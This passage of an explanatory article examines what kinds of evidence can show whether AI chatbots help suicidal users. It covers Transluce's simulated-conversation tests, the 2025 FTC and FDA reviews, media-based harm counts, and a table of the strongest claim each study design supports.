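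Developers also decide who sees the data. Zuromski and colleagues point out that only the companies know how many users click on a crisis resource, and that crisis services would have to help confirm whether those users made contact. OpenAI and Anthropic gave an outside group, Transluce, anonymised information about real conversations on mental health, which it used to make its tests more realistic. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Newer versions responded much better to obvious crises but still had trouble with role-play and creative writing about suicide. A similar arrangement could give researchers figures on what real users did after their conversations.

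### Proposals and first steps in 2025 and 2026

Regulators began asking for better evidence in 2025. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into how chatbot companies measure negative effects on children and teenagers, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. In November, the FDA's digital health advisers met to discuss medical devices that use generative AI to treat mental illness. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by then, but none of this kind.

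The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. They wanted trials with few exclusions and a better comparison than a waiting list, which would address two weaknesses in the Therabot trial. They also wanted developers to measure how well patients function in daily life and how often the device misses danger. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that monitoring after release should match the evidence collected beforehand, so a company that measured symptoms in its trial would keep measuring them afterward.

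These are sensible standards, but the meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its advisers cannot make rules. Speakers disagreed about how to regulate a product that keeps changing. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their process. Diana Zuckerman of the health research group NCHR doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up. Two other speakers called for a national registry of long-term outcomes.

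A registry would improve on the present record of harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found 36 cases in 71 news articles. Journalists are more likely to report a death than a sleepless month or a crisis that passed, so these cases cannot show how common any harm is. The FDA's advisers wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events. This would catch more cases, but calculating a rate would also require a count of users.

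Companies have done more to add safeguards than to measure outcomes. Some now let users contact a crisis line from within the chat, according to Zuromski and colleagues, but nobody has published how often young people do so. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of Slingshot AI's chatbot, reported an end-to-end false-negative rate of 0.50%. That rate measures how often the system missed risk, not whether users were safer afterwards. No developer of a general-purpose chatbot seems to have announced a randomised trial that follows suicidal users.

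### What each kind of evidence can support

People easily mistake one kind of evidence for another. OpenAI's hard self-harm test in October 2025 found a 91% compliance rate. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time", where "this" meant directing people to professional help. But a reply could fail the test for other reasons, and OpenAI had warned that its error rates on hard conversations did not represent ordinary use. The opposite mistake would be to say that ChatGPT helps 91% of suicidal users. The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence can support when the research is done well.

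| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Detection results on labelled test messages | The model flags test messages |
| Graded replies to scripted or simulated users | The model's replies meet the chosen criteria in these tests |
| Graded replies from real conversations | The model replied this well to the users whom the detector found |
| A count of crisis notices or alerts | The system sent this many |
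| Follow-up of users with no comparison group | These users got better or worse, for unknown reasons |
| Random assignment, with clicks as the outcome | One version leads more users to open a crisis resource |
| Random assignment, with contacts confirmed by services | One version leads more users to reach help |
| Random encouragement, with nearly everyone followed up | Offering the feature changes the measured outcome |
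| Staged release in random order, with regional records | Recorded attempts or deaths fall in regions that have the feature |
| Random assignment, with a validated scale and little dropout | Users have fewer suicidal thoughts with one version than with the other |
| Random assignment, with attempts recorded for nearly everyone | Fewer users attempt suicide with one version than with the other |
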